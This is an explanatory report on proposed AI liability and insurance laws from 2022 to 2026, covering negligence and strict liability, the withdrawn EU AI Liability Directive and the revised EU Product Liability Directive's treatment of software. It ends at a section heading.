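# What happened to proposed AI liability and insurance legislation, 2022 to 2026

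## How a liability law could raise the cost of frontier AI

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. Between 2022 and 2026, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States proposed changing that law so that AI companies would pay for harm more often or have to insure against it. The proposals included the EU's AI Liability Directive and revised Product Liability Directive, California's SB 1047, the state bills that followed it, a series of bills in Congress, and several compulsory insurance schemes. Supporters hoped that the threat of paying would make developers more careful. Critics feared that liability would harm the whole industry. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), warned that it could bring the dynamism of American software to "a dramatic halt". Both views assume that such laws would cost developers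 a noticeable amount of money, which is far from certain.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A deployer is a person or company that puts an AI system to use, rather than the one that built it. Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them, already applies to both, and any new statute would add to it. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort law as America's default mechanism for governing frontier AI.

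### One injury under three rules

In December 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a child in Colorado plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) lists the incident among the early harms and near misses of autonomous AI. In a hypothetical case that does involve an injury, a hardware chain offers customers a home-repair assistant that runs on a frontier developer's model. A customer asks how to replace a socket, the assistant doesn't tell her to cut the power, and she is severely burned. She sues the chain and the developer.

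Under a negligence rule, also called fault-based liability, she wins only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four things she must prove: the defendant owed her a duty of care, it breached that duty by acting unreasonably, the breach caused the harm, and she suffered harm. Duty and harm are easy to prove here. A company owes a general duty of care to everyone whose person or property it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it, according to an article in Lawfare, an American legal publication.

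Breach is harder to establish, and American lawyers often explain it with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was smaller than the likelihood of harm P times its magnitude L. Suppose a filter for questions about live wiring costs $200,000 a year and a serious burn does $5 million of damage. If the yearly chance of such a burn without the filter is 1%, P × L is $50,000 and leaving the filter out is reasonable. With enough users to raise that chance to 10%, P × L is $500,000 and leaving it out is negligent. *Unsettled Law* (2024) holds that this formula is still the best way to understand harms from AI, though it prints the inequality backwards.

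Under strict liability, an injured person must show that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two classic examples, rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability mainly to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks even when done carefully. Giving repair advice does not qualify. Weil wants the law to treat developing frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. One reason he gives is that negligence requires a missed precaution, so a court could not find negligence when a model causes harm that no known precaution would have prevented.

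Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disputes this. A court can find that releasing a dangerous model at all was unreasonable, much as courts have found that some drugs should never have gone on sale. He also objects to strict liability itself. A general-purpose model benefits many people who never pay its developer, so a developer that must pay for every harm but collects only part of the benefit will hold back useful functions, such as answers about safe doses of medicine. In reply, Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target a subsidy precisely enough to influence a developer's decision about one kind of answer, and he seems right on that narrow point.

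Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm from a defective product. The customer must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her burns. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes a manufacturing defect, which affects one item or batch, from defects of design or warning, which affect every item sold. Her complaint would be about design or warning, since other customers use the same assistant. Under California's standard jury instruction on design, she must show that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is considerably easier for her than proving ordinary negligence. Lawyers call product liability "strict", but the term is only partly accurate because weighing risks and benefits resembles the Hand formula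 for negligence.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that a federal trial court in Florida treated a Character.AI chatbot as a product in 2025, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, but that a California state court refused to treat social media platforms that way in 2023. In his view, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

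### Why the customer may lose anyway

Nobody can trace a particular bad answer back through a model's internal workings to its training. In a negligence claim, however, the customer must prove that the developer's carelessness caused her burns. If the developer skipped a round of testing, she has to show that the testing would have exposed the fault and that the developer would then have corrected the model or withheld it.

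Ramakrishnan thinks scholars make too much of this opacity. Courts judge a carmaker by its policies, release decisions and accident rates, and they can judge an AI company the same way. They also relax the rules on causation when a whole class of deserving plaintiffs would otherwise lose. Some courts let the jury infer causation if a defendant's carelessness raised the chance of a certain type of accident and that type of accident followed. But this depends on the judge, so a plaintiff cannot count on it when deciding whether to sue.

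An injured customer has a harder time recovering damages when several companies are involved. The hardware chain can blame the model, the developer can blame the way the chain adapted it, and both can blame the customer for touching a live wire. Haykel counts four states and the District of Columbia where a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. In another 33 states, she recovers nothing once her share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. Only 12 states reduce her damages in proportion to her fault, however large it is.

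Evidence is another problem for the customer, because the developer holds the test results, logs and internal emails, and the customer needs an expert to interpret them. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the best-qualified outsiders used to work at the frontier companies, and he thinks it reasonable to assume that many still have a financial stake in them. Their organisations also rely on the companies' goodwill for access to models. The standard the expert should apply is unclear too, because lawyers have never agreed on what counts as careful software development. This may be changing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards already carry legal force, since American courts measure negligence against reasonable practice.

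These difficulties make litigation slower, more expensive and less certain, so plaintiffs will settle for less. They don't make a suit hopeless, however. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, has alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

### What a statute can change

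A legislature can help the customer without changing the basic rule of liability. It can create a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves it. Haykel suggests a version in which a victim would show that her injury resulted from an AI agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The court would then presume the developer liable unless it showed that it had met the applicable standards or, where none existed, had kept reasonable safeguards in place. A statute can also let courts order disclosure of technical records. This adds more in most of Europe than in the United States, where plaintiffs already obtain much of this material through ordinary pre-trial discovery.

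Other tools change who can bring a case and what the company pays. A private right of action lets injured people sue under a statute without waiting for a public authority. With a civil penalty, the company pays the state for breaching the statute, and the state may be able to collect even if nobody has been injured. Compulsory insurance requires a company to buy cover before carrying on an activity. Legislatures often pair it with strict liability, according to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), and motor insurance is a familiar example.

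Legislation can also make the customer's position worse. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions; Haykel discusses immunity in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures. Federal law can also override state law, which is called preemption. Because American tort law is mostly state law, a single act of Congress could displace both a new state statute and some of the older tort rules. Congress has shielded technology companies before, through Section 230, a 1996 provision under which internet companies are not treated as the publishers of what other people post. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes this provision and argues that a company's own AI-written summaries are different.

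### From legal rule to cost

The most direct cost of a liability law is the extra money that a developer can expect to pay to victims. Let p be the chance in a given year of a harm for which the law allows compensation, s the chance that such a harm ends in payment, and D the size of the payment. Then:

added expected payments per year = (p × s × D under the new law) − (p × s × D under the old law)

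Suppose, using invented figures, that p = 5%, D = $200 million, and s = 20% under the old law, meaning that one such harm in five leads to payment. The expected payment is 5% × 20% × $200 million, or $2 million a year. If a new presumption raises s to 50%, the expected payment rises by $3 million to $5 million a year. The increase equals 0.3% of a $1 billion training budget.

Presumptions and disclosure orders raise s, and safe harbours lower it. A statute that allows claims for new kinds of injury raises p. This can matter a good deal, because negligence law today gives little protection against purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless, where the consumer may have no claim against anybody. Punitive damages raise D. Civil penalties have to be counted separately, since they do not depend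 on a victim's claim.

The numbers in the formula must be large before a developer would notice the added cost. For the same rise in s to add $100 million a year, with p still at 5%, D would have to be about $6.7 billion. The formula omits lawyers' fees and damage to reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites research that found the reputational risk of a lawsuit deters companies more than the possible financial loss.

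An insurer charges the expected loss plus its own expenses and profit. For a developer with full cover, the premium replaces most of the expected liability payments, so adding the two together would count the loss twice. Compliance is a separate expense that covers testing, record-keeping, audits and legal advice. Liability can also reduce some of this spending. Test results may help a company prove that it was careful, but a plaintiff's lawyer can also use them to show what the company knew, and Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating some risks at all.

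Delay may cost the most. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day and a legal review delays its release by two weeks. The developer would forgo $70 million, more than twenty times the added payments in the first example, though it would recover part of that later if customers waited.

### Companies that cannot pay

A developer cannot lose more to a lawsuit than it owns. If a company with $5 billion causes $200 billion in harm, it can lose at most $5 billion, and the victims or the public bear the remaining $195 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this point, which goes back to the economist Steven Shavell, to small firms that sell automated legal help to thousands of users: they have reason to disregard any liability beyond their assets.

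Ramakrishnan gives the example of a frontier developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose a basic safety programme for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million, each reducing the risk further. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures, assuming that the developer is strictly liable and certain to pay damages up to the value of its assets.

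| Step | Extra cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected loss the company avoids | Expected harm society avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to basic | $10 million | 2% to 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | 1% to 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | 0.5% to 0.1% | $20 million | $800 million |

A company that considers only its own losses buys only the basic programme, although each further step would be worth far more to society than it costs. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence does somewhat better, because a company that buys the comprehensive programme is more likely to persuade a jury that it was careful and owes nothing, but he concedes that the problem is still severe. A company already facing ruin may also take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

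In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined whether frontier developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Many of the start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors' willingness to put in more money. His figures date from 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Both valuations have risen since.

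Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy, because it turns a loss the company would never have to bear into a premium it must pay every year. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), borrows the model of nuclear power: strict liability for the developer alone, capped well above what the company could pay from its own assets, and backed by insurance. Yet Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, came to doubt that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion or $80 billion in cash against a major accident, because they care more about the race for market share.

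### Three tests of a real cost

A liability law adds to the cost of building frontier AI only if it imposes more liability than existing law does. Developers have always been liable for negligence, and people were suing them before most of the new bills reached a vote. A statute that only restates the duty of reasonable care leaves p, s and D unchanged.

The cost must also fall on development, not only on deployment. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, as the deployer. Even when one company both develops and deploys a model, it may be liable only for the deployment. A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for its AI search summaries, but Google could escape that liability by withdrawing the summaries and still train as many models as before. Product liability has a similar limit, because it applies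 to products that a company sells or distributes. It would not cover a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally, or one that fails to prevent its theft. Deployers can pass some of their costs back to developers by demanding indemnities or lower prices, but that depends on their bargaining power.

Finally, the cost must be large enough to change a training or release decision. Ramakrishnan estimates that the frontier companies and their cloud partners spend hundreds of billions of dollars, so $3 million a year would be negligible. A smaller cost may still change a narrower decision, such as whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone could then copy) or sell a chatbot to the general public when business customers would bring in as much money with fewer lawsuits.

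## The EU AI Liability Directive, from proposal in 2022 to withdrawal in 2025

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability laws together. One would update the EU's product liability rules. The other, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), would help people who sue under their own country's fault-based rules. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, must both approve a directive. Each member state then passes its own legislation to achieve what the directive requires, a step called transposition.

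The Commission wanted both laws because each covers claims that the other misses. Product liability applies to producers and mainly compensates individuals for injury or damaged property. A fault-based claim can be brought against anyone who was careless, including a business that only used an AI system, and can cover any loss that national law recognises. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) did not change national rules on compensable damage or create new grounds for suing. In the formula given earlier, it would have raised s, the chance that a harm ends in payment, and left p and D unchanged.

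In 2020, the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, which businesses opposed. The Commission instead chose rebuttable presumptions, which it considered the least intrusive tool available, and left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the transposition deadline.

### One claim under Articles 3 and 4

Suppose a logistics company buys software that automatically rejects weaker job applications. It rejects a woman with ten years' experience within minutes, and she then learns that several men with less experience got interviews. She suspects that the vendor trained the software on old hiring decisions that favoured men. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats recruitment software as high-risk, so the vendor must meet standards for its training data and keep technical records. However, the Act gives the applicant no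 right to see those records.

Article 3 of the AILD would have given her a way to get this evidence. She would first ask the vendor or the employer for it. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure before she sued anybody, provided she presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. The judge could then order disclosure of whatever was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. She might receive the vendor's records of its bias checks, for example, but not the whole training set. If she had already sued the employer and also wanted the vendor's records, she would first have to make every proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the employer.

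If she sues the vendor and it disobeys a disclosure order, the court would presume the breach that the evidence was meant to prove, in this case that the vendor failed to use training data of adequate quality. The vendor could still try to show that its data met the standard. Its earlier refusal of her private request would not trigger the presumption.

Article 4 deals with causation, and only with part of it. Her case has two causal links: the vendor's bad data led the software to reject her, and the rejection led to her loss. The court would presume the first link if she met three conditions:

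1. She has proved the vendor's fault, or the court has presumed it under Article 3. The fault must be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
2. It is reasonably likely that the fault influenced the software's output.
3. She has proved that the output caused her damage.

Poor training data could satisfy the first two conditions, but a failure to register the software with an authority could not, because registration is unlikely to affect whom the software rejects. The third condition still leaves her with a good deal to prove. If she claims lost wages, she may have to show that she would have got the job, and national law would decide which of her losses count.

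Article 4 also limited the kinds of fault that counted in a claim against the provider of a high-risk system. She would have to show that the provider had breached the AI Act's requirements on data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, or had failed to immediately correct or withdraw a faulty system. In a claim against the employer, she could show that it had not followed the instructions for use or had fed the software irrelevant data.

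The vendor could still rebut the presumption by proving that the software rejected everyone without a certain licence and that the claimant did not have one. It could also stop the court from applying the presumption at all by showing that she could reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission intended this exception to encourage disclosure. But if she obtained the records under Article 3, she might lose the presumption under Article 4, and Austria later asked whether that was the intended result.

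A rejected job applicant's claim might have fallen outside the directive. Recital 15 of the proposal's preamble said there was no need to cover damage from human decisions that an AI system had only informed. If a personnel manager had looked at the software's score and then rejected the applicant, the Commission would have regarded the manager's decision as the cause. The law professor Philipp Hacker warned in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022) that companies could evade the rules by having staff rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. Belgium's government repeated his warning two years later. Czechia pointed out that EU law already shifts the burden of proof in some discrimination cases, and that such liability may not require fault. The applicant might therefore have done better to sue under equality law than under the directive.

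### How far it reached frontier developers

If the vendor had built its software on an OpenAI model, the applicant could not have used Article 3 to get OpenAI's records. Courts could order disclosure only from the provider or user of the high-risk system, or from someone with a provider's obligations. A company that only supplied the underlying model was none of these. By 2024 the final AI Act had placed separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. France then questioned the point of a liability directive that did not cover those developers.

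Article 4 was broader and extended to AI systems outside the high-risk category, which would include most uses of a general chatbot, but only where the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link between fault and output. Many claimants could probably have met that test because large models are opaque.

Recital 15 would have been a bigger obstacle to suing a chatbot's developer. Read literally, it would have excluded the claim of the burned customer in the earlier example, because she acted on a home-repair assistant's advice. It would also have excluded many other claims in which a chatbot's answer leads someone to do something harmful. The directive would have suited claims about AI agents better, since an agent can delete a company's files without a human deciding to do so. The Commission published its proposal two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and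 plainly had cleaning robots and screening software in mind.

### The Commission's estimates

The Commission compared three options. The first eased the burden of proof. The second added strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, which could be coupled with compulsory insurance. The Commission chose the third, which adopted the first option immediately and postponed a decision on strict liability and compulsory insurance.

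Before proposing the directive, the European Commission consulted the public between October 2021 and January 2022 and received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported making it easier for claimants to prove their case, and also wanted strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate. Smaller firms were more willing than large ones to accept measures that helped claimants, perhaps because they expected to make claims themselves when AI they had bought went wrong.

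The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) estimated the added value of the EU's AI market at between €500 million and €1.1 billion in 2025. The Commission reasoned that businesses would sell more across borders under one predictable set of rules, and that people would trust AI more if they could expect compensation. A 2020 survey lent this some support. Among European companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started, 43% named liability as an external obstacle, making it the most commonly named one.

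The Commission expected general liability insurance premiums across the EU to rise by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year. Subtracting this from the benefit would not give the net gain, because extra sales are not profit and premiums are only one of the costs of being sued. The Commission conceded that it lacked the data for a robust estimate, since most of the products concerned were not yet on sale. Its most detailed calculation was for robot vacuum cleaners, for which it predicted a welfare gain of €30 million to €54 million.

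The low premium estimate suggests that the Commission expected the directive to change the outcome of few cases, or of small ones. If one frontier developer had paid the entire upper estimate for all of Europe, it would have spent the equivalent of 1.6% of a €1 billion training budget. Nobody had tried to estimate the directive's effect on a company that trains general-purpose models.

### Two years of waiting, then objections

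The Parliament and the Council suspended work on the directive until they had finished the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. They returned to it in 2024, but France later recalled that at a meeting on 17 May, most member states, itself included, had expressed major reservations about continuing. In July the Commission sent an updated text, which mostly adjusted definitions and references to match the AI Act.

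The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which led on the directive, had ordered its own impact assessment, written by Hacker. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, found that the Commission had not explored enough policy options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, above all for strict liability. He recommended extending the directive to software in general, general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems. Noerr's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a law firm's summary of the study, gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that the directive would then cover. Hacker also discussed combining fault-based with strict liability, and recommended replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

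Hacker's version might have mattered to frontier developers. In 2022 he had wanted general-purpose models to face high-risk liability rules only in specific high-risk uses, so he had since moved some way towards regulating them. But his study made the directive harder to pass. Denmark cited it as a reason for caution, arguing that a presumption covering all AI would push suppliers of low-risk systems to pay for safeguards designed for high-risk ones.

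The governments' objections appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a collection of written comments from fourteen member states. France wanted no further negotiations. It said its courts could already order a party to produce evidence and presume a causal link, and that the new product rules also covered AI. Sweden wanted the presumptions removed because they conflicted with its judges' freedom to weigh evidence. Finland strongly opposed any disclosure procedure before a lawsuit.

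The most damaging criticism came from governments that liked the directive's aims. The Netherlands supported a presumption of causation but concluded that Article 4 would make things harder for Dutch claimants. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair, either because the software failed to recognise the chair or because the steering failed. To meet Article 4's third condition, the claimant would have to prove that the software was responsible, which is the kind of thing people struggle to prove about AI. The Dutch also expected defendants to prolong cases by arguing over whether the presumption applied.

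Belgium found a similar flaw in the rules for companies that use AI. A duty to monitor a system normally begins after the system has produced an output, so a failure to monitor cannot have caused that output, and a defendant could easily rebut the presumption that it did. Belgium also asked why people harmed by low-risk systems should get less protection, when a system's risk category does not affect how hard it is to prove what went wrong.

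Hungary, which chaired meetings of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2024, tried to save Article 4 by cutting most of it. The Council's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024) removed the requirement to show a breach of a particular kind of duty, the "reasonably likely" test, the distinction between high-risk and other systems, and the exception for claimants who already had enough evidence. Claimants would still have had to prove fault and that the output caused the damage. This draft was more threatening to frontier developers than the original because a claimant injured by a chatbot would no longer have had to persuade the court that proof was excessively difficult.

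EU governments discussed the simplified draft on 11 November. Luca Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that a large share of them still saw no added value in the directive. France, Italy and Denmark were the most vocal in trying to block it.

### The withdrawal

The Commission listed the AILD for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February. It gave "No foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*).

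A week later, the Parliament's internal market committee, which had to give an opinion on the directive, voted to keep working on it, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. But most of the committee did not want the directive either. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted the opinion, had called its adoption "premature and unnecessary" in January and wanted to see the full effect of the new product rules first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called the directive "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic", according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"* reported that the committee recommended rejection on 20 May by 32 votes to 15.

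Axel Voss, the German MEP who led work on the directive in the Legal Affairs Committee, had planned to publish a draft report in June 2025 and hold a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. Instead, the Commission confirmed its decision to withdraw the proposal at a meeting on 16 July 2025 and published the formal notice on 6 October. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* gives these dates.

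The Parliament could still have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal, but on 3 December 2025 its Legal Affairs Committee decided by an overwhelming majority not to sue. The centre-right opposed a lawsuit. The directive's supporters on the left gave way because they did not want to weaken a separate lawsuit over the withdrawal of a patent bill, according to *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bertuzzi concluded that the vote probably ended the proposal for good, and the Parliament's tracking page records no later attempt to revive it.

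Even without the withdrawal, the directive would not have cost a frontier developer anything by December 2026. Voss's timetable put the Parliament's vote in February 2026. Member states would then have had two years from the directive's entry into force to transpose it, and it would have applied only to damage that occurred after that period. Even if the Council had agreed at once, the directive could not have covered any damage before 2028.

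### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission's "no foreseeable agreement" was a reasonable forecast. Governments had been voicing strong doubts since at least May 2024, and Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* found the Parliament split along party lines, with the centre-right and conservatives broadly in favour of scrapping the directive. Voss, himself from the centre-right, could not count on his own group. However, the Parliament had not adopted a position, and Poland, which began chairing the Council's meetings in January 2025, had expressed interest in continuing. Croatia accepted the presumption of causation, and Austria, Lithuania and Italy could have accepted some version of one.

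Overlap with other EU law explains much of the governments' reluctance. *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported in October 2024 that several governments questioned the directive's rationale, pointing to the new product rules, existing national law and the lack of court cases. The lack of cases was hard to answer, because the Commission had proposed the directive to address a problem it expected, and two years later opponents could still say they had not seen it.

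The Commission could have left the proposal pending, and the drive to simplify EU regulation probably explains why it acted in February 2025. In the same work programme, it also planned to withdraw a proposal on the assignment of claims, a technical matter of private law unrelated to AI, and again cited the lack of a foreseeable agreement. This suggests that it was clearing out stalled files. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Commission official Ioana Mazilescu told the internal market committee that the main reason for the withdrawal was the difficulty of the file. The directive's supporters in the Parliament blamed the technology industry's push for simpler rules.

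American pressure is the weakest explanation for the withdrawal. *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive following criticism from US Vice President* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) connected the withdrawal with J. D. Vance's criticism at the AI summit in Paris. Vance spoke on 11 February, the day the Commission adopted its programme, so his speech is very unlikely to have caused the decision. Earlier private lobbying may have played a part, and industry wanted the directive withdrawn. But the governments had put their main objections on record while Joe Biden was still president, and many of those objections concerned real defects in the text.

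### What remains for national law

As critics of the withdrawal argued, the new product rules do not replace the AILD. An article on LexBlog about Hacker's study identifies discrimination and purely financial loss as harms that product liability does not adequately cover. The rejected job applicant, for example, has suffered no injury and lost no property. Voss argued that people like this applicant would now face 27 different liability laws, and warned of a "Wild West". A further study for the Parliament concluded in July 2025 that neither the AILD nor the product directive was enough and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

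Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, disagreed. In *Updated key messages on AILD*, it argued that national tort law already deals with losses outside the product rules. It saw no proof that such losses would be central to future AI claims, and therefore no case for changing every country's court procedure. It added that claimants would still shop around for the most favourable country, because the AILD left most of tort law unharmonised. Insurers had an interest in the outcome because they pay many of these claims, but the last point is correct. It also weakens Voss's argument, since the AILD would have left 27 liability laws in place and added a few common rules of evidence.

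Whether national law is good enough depends on the country. The governments' comments of October 2024 show how much their rules on evidence differ.

| Country | Court-ordered evidence before a lawsuit | View of the AILD |
|---|---|---|
| France | Available, including from third parties | Negotiations should not resume |
| Netherlands | Available on conditions | Supported a much simpler presumption |
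| Sweden | Available if the evidence may be lost | Wanted the presumptions removed |
| Finland | Available if the evidence may be lost | Strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit |
| Czechia | Disclosure in competition cases only; otherwise limited to securing evidence at risk | Wanted Article 4 considerably simplified |
| Lithuania | Limited to securing evidence at risk | Would keep the presumption with fewer conditions |
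| Austria | Generally unavailable | Accepted a presumption but doubted the directive's practical value |
| Belgium | Unavailable | Would have preferred AI rules inside the product directive |

France resisted the directive, which would have changed little there, and could fairly say that it did not need Article 3. Belgium and Lithuania, where the directive would have changed the most, objected because Article 3 clashed with their procedural rules.

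Rules on legal costs also vary by country. A claimant who cannot tell whether the vendor, the employer or the model's developer was at fault may sue the wrong one first. In Finland, she would have to pay that defendant's legal costs and could not later recover them from the right one. The AILD's disclosure orders would have helped her choose before suing, at least between the vendor and the employer. This was probably the AILD's most useful feature. The product directive has no equivalent, because its disclosure rules apply only after a claimant has sued.

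National law can apply to frontier developers without the directive, as the German ruling against Google over its AI search summaries shows. The court in that case could read the harmful output. But when a claim depends on what a developer did or failed to do during training, a European claimant has only the procedures her own country's courts provide to prove it.

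## The revised EU Product Liability Directive and its coverage of software, 2022 to December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD), the other law that the Commission proposed on 28 September 2022, did pass. It makes manufacturers of defective software, including AI, pay for certain kinds of harm even if they took every reasonable care. The European Parliament approved it on 12 March 2024, the Council followed on 10 October, and it entered into force on 8 December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it into national law.

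### The 1985 directive and the dispute over software

The revised PLD replaces a 1985 directive that already made producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The 1985 directive defined a product as "all movables" and included electricity. Software built into a car's brakes was plainly part of the car, and a program sold on a disc could count as an object. A downloaded app or a service running on a remote server was much harder to fit into the definition. The mention of electricity could mean either that a product need not be a solid thing or that lawmakers had named the only intangible they meant to include.

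In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice weakened the legal position of people harmed by bad advice. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that inaccurate advice is a service and does not make the newspaper that prints it a defective product.

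The 1985 rules also excluded property damage below €500 and let each country cap a producer's total liability for injuries from the same defect. Germany set its cap at €85 million.

### Software, models and information

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the main dispute by adding software to the definition of a product. According to Recital 13, the rules apply however the software is supplied, whether as a program on a laptop or a service in the cloud. The recital also treats AI system providers, as defined in the AI Act, as manufacturers.

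A frontier model on its own is not an AI system under the AI Act, which treats a general-purpose model as part of a system once somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. OpenAI provides a system when it offers ChatGPT to the public, but only a model when it licenses one to another company. This distinction probably matters little for liability, because a model is software in the ordinary meaning of the word. If a court disagreed, the developer's hosting of the model could still count as a "related service", a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Software and related services can both be components, and suppliers of defective components can be liable.

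The exemption for free and open-source software applies only to software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a model online is exempt, but a company that gives one away may not be, because commercial supply can be free of charge and Recital 14 treats software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, tentatively reached a similar view about a free tool on a company's website. Open-weight models may not qualify if their licences forbid some uses, since the recital describes licences that let anyone run, change and redistribute the software. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, rather than the software's author, is liable for defects in the software.

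For chatbots, the least certain point is the line between software, which the directive covers, and information, which Recital 13 excludes. The recital's examples of information are media files, e-books and mere source code, which is consistent with the horseradish ruling. A developer could argue that a chatbot's false answer is also information, and that the burned customer in the earlier example followed bad advice much as the newspaper's reader did. She could reply that the chatbot generated its answer by running, unlike a newspaper printing text someone had written, and that the recital describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Treating every chatbot answer as mere information would also mean that the express inclusion of AI providers had little effect on the best-known AI products. Her argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet heard it. The revised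 PLD does not exclude harm that comes about through a human decision, so she would avoid the obstacle she faced under the AILD.

### What makes an AI product defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular user expected. Unlike the Californian test, Article 7 does not expressly provide for weighing a design's benefits against its risks, although German courts have in the past asked whether a safer design was possible and reasonable.

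Several factors in Article 7 bear directly on AI. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including predictable misuse by groups such as children, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, so a developer cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody programmed the harmful response. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes will not help much either, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Poor cybersecurity can also be a defect, for example when a product does not meet the security requirements that apply to it.

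Other provisions protect developers. Releasing a better model does not by itself prove the previous one defective, which matters to companies that replace their models every few months. A recall does not create a presumption of defect, so a company can withdraw a model without conceding a lawsuit. However, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All copies of a model version are identical, so one successful claimant could make the next case easier.

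A manufacturer remains responsible for its product after release for as long as it can supply updates. During that period, it cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after release if the cause was an update or the lack of one needed for safety. The revised PLD does not require companies to issue updates, but a company that leaves a known vulnerability unfixed may be liable for the resulting harm. For a frontier model that runs on its developer's own servers, this period lasts until the developer switches the model off.

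### Which losses count

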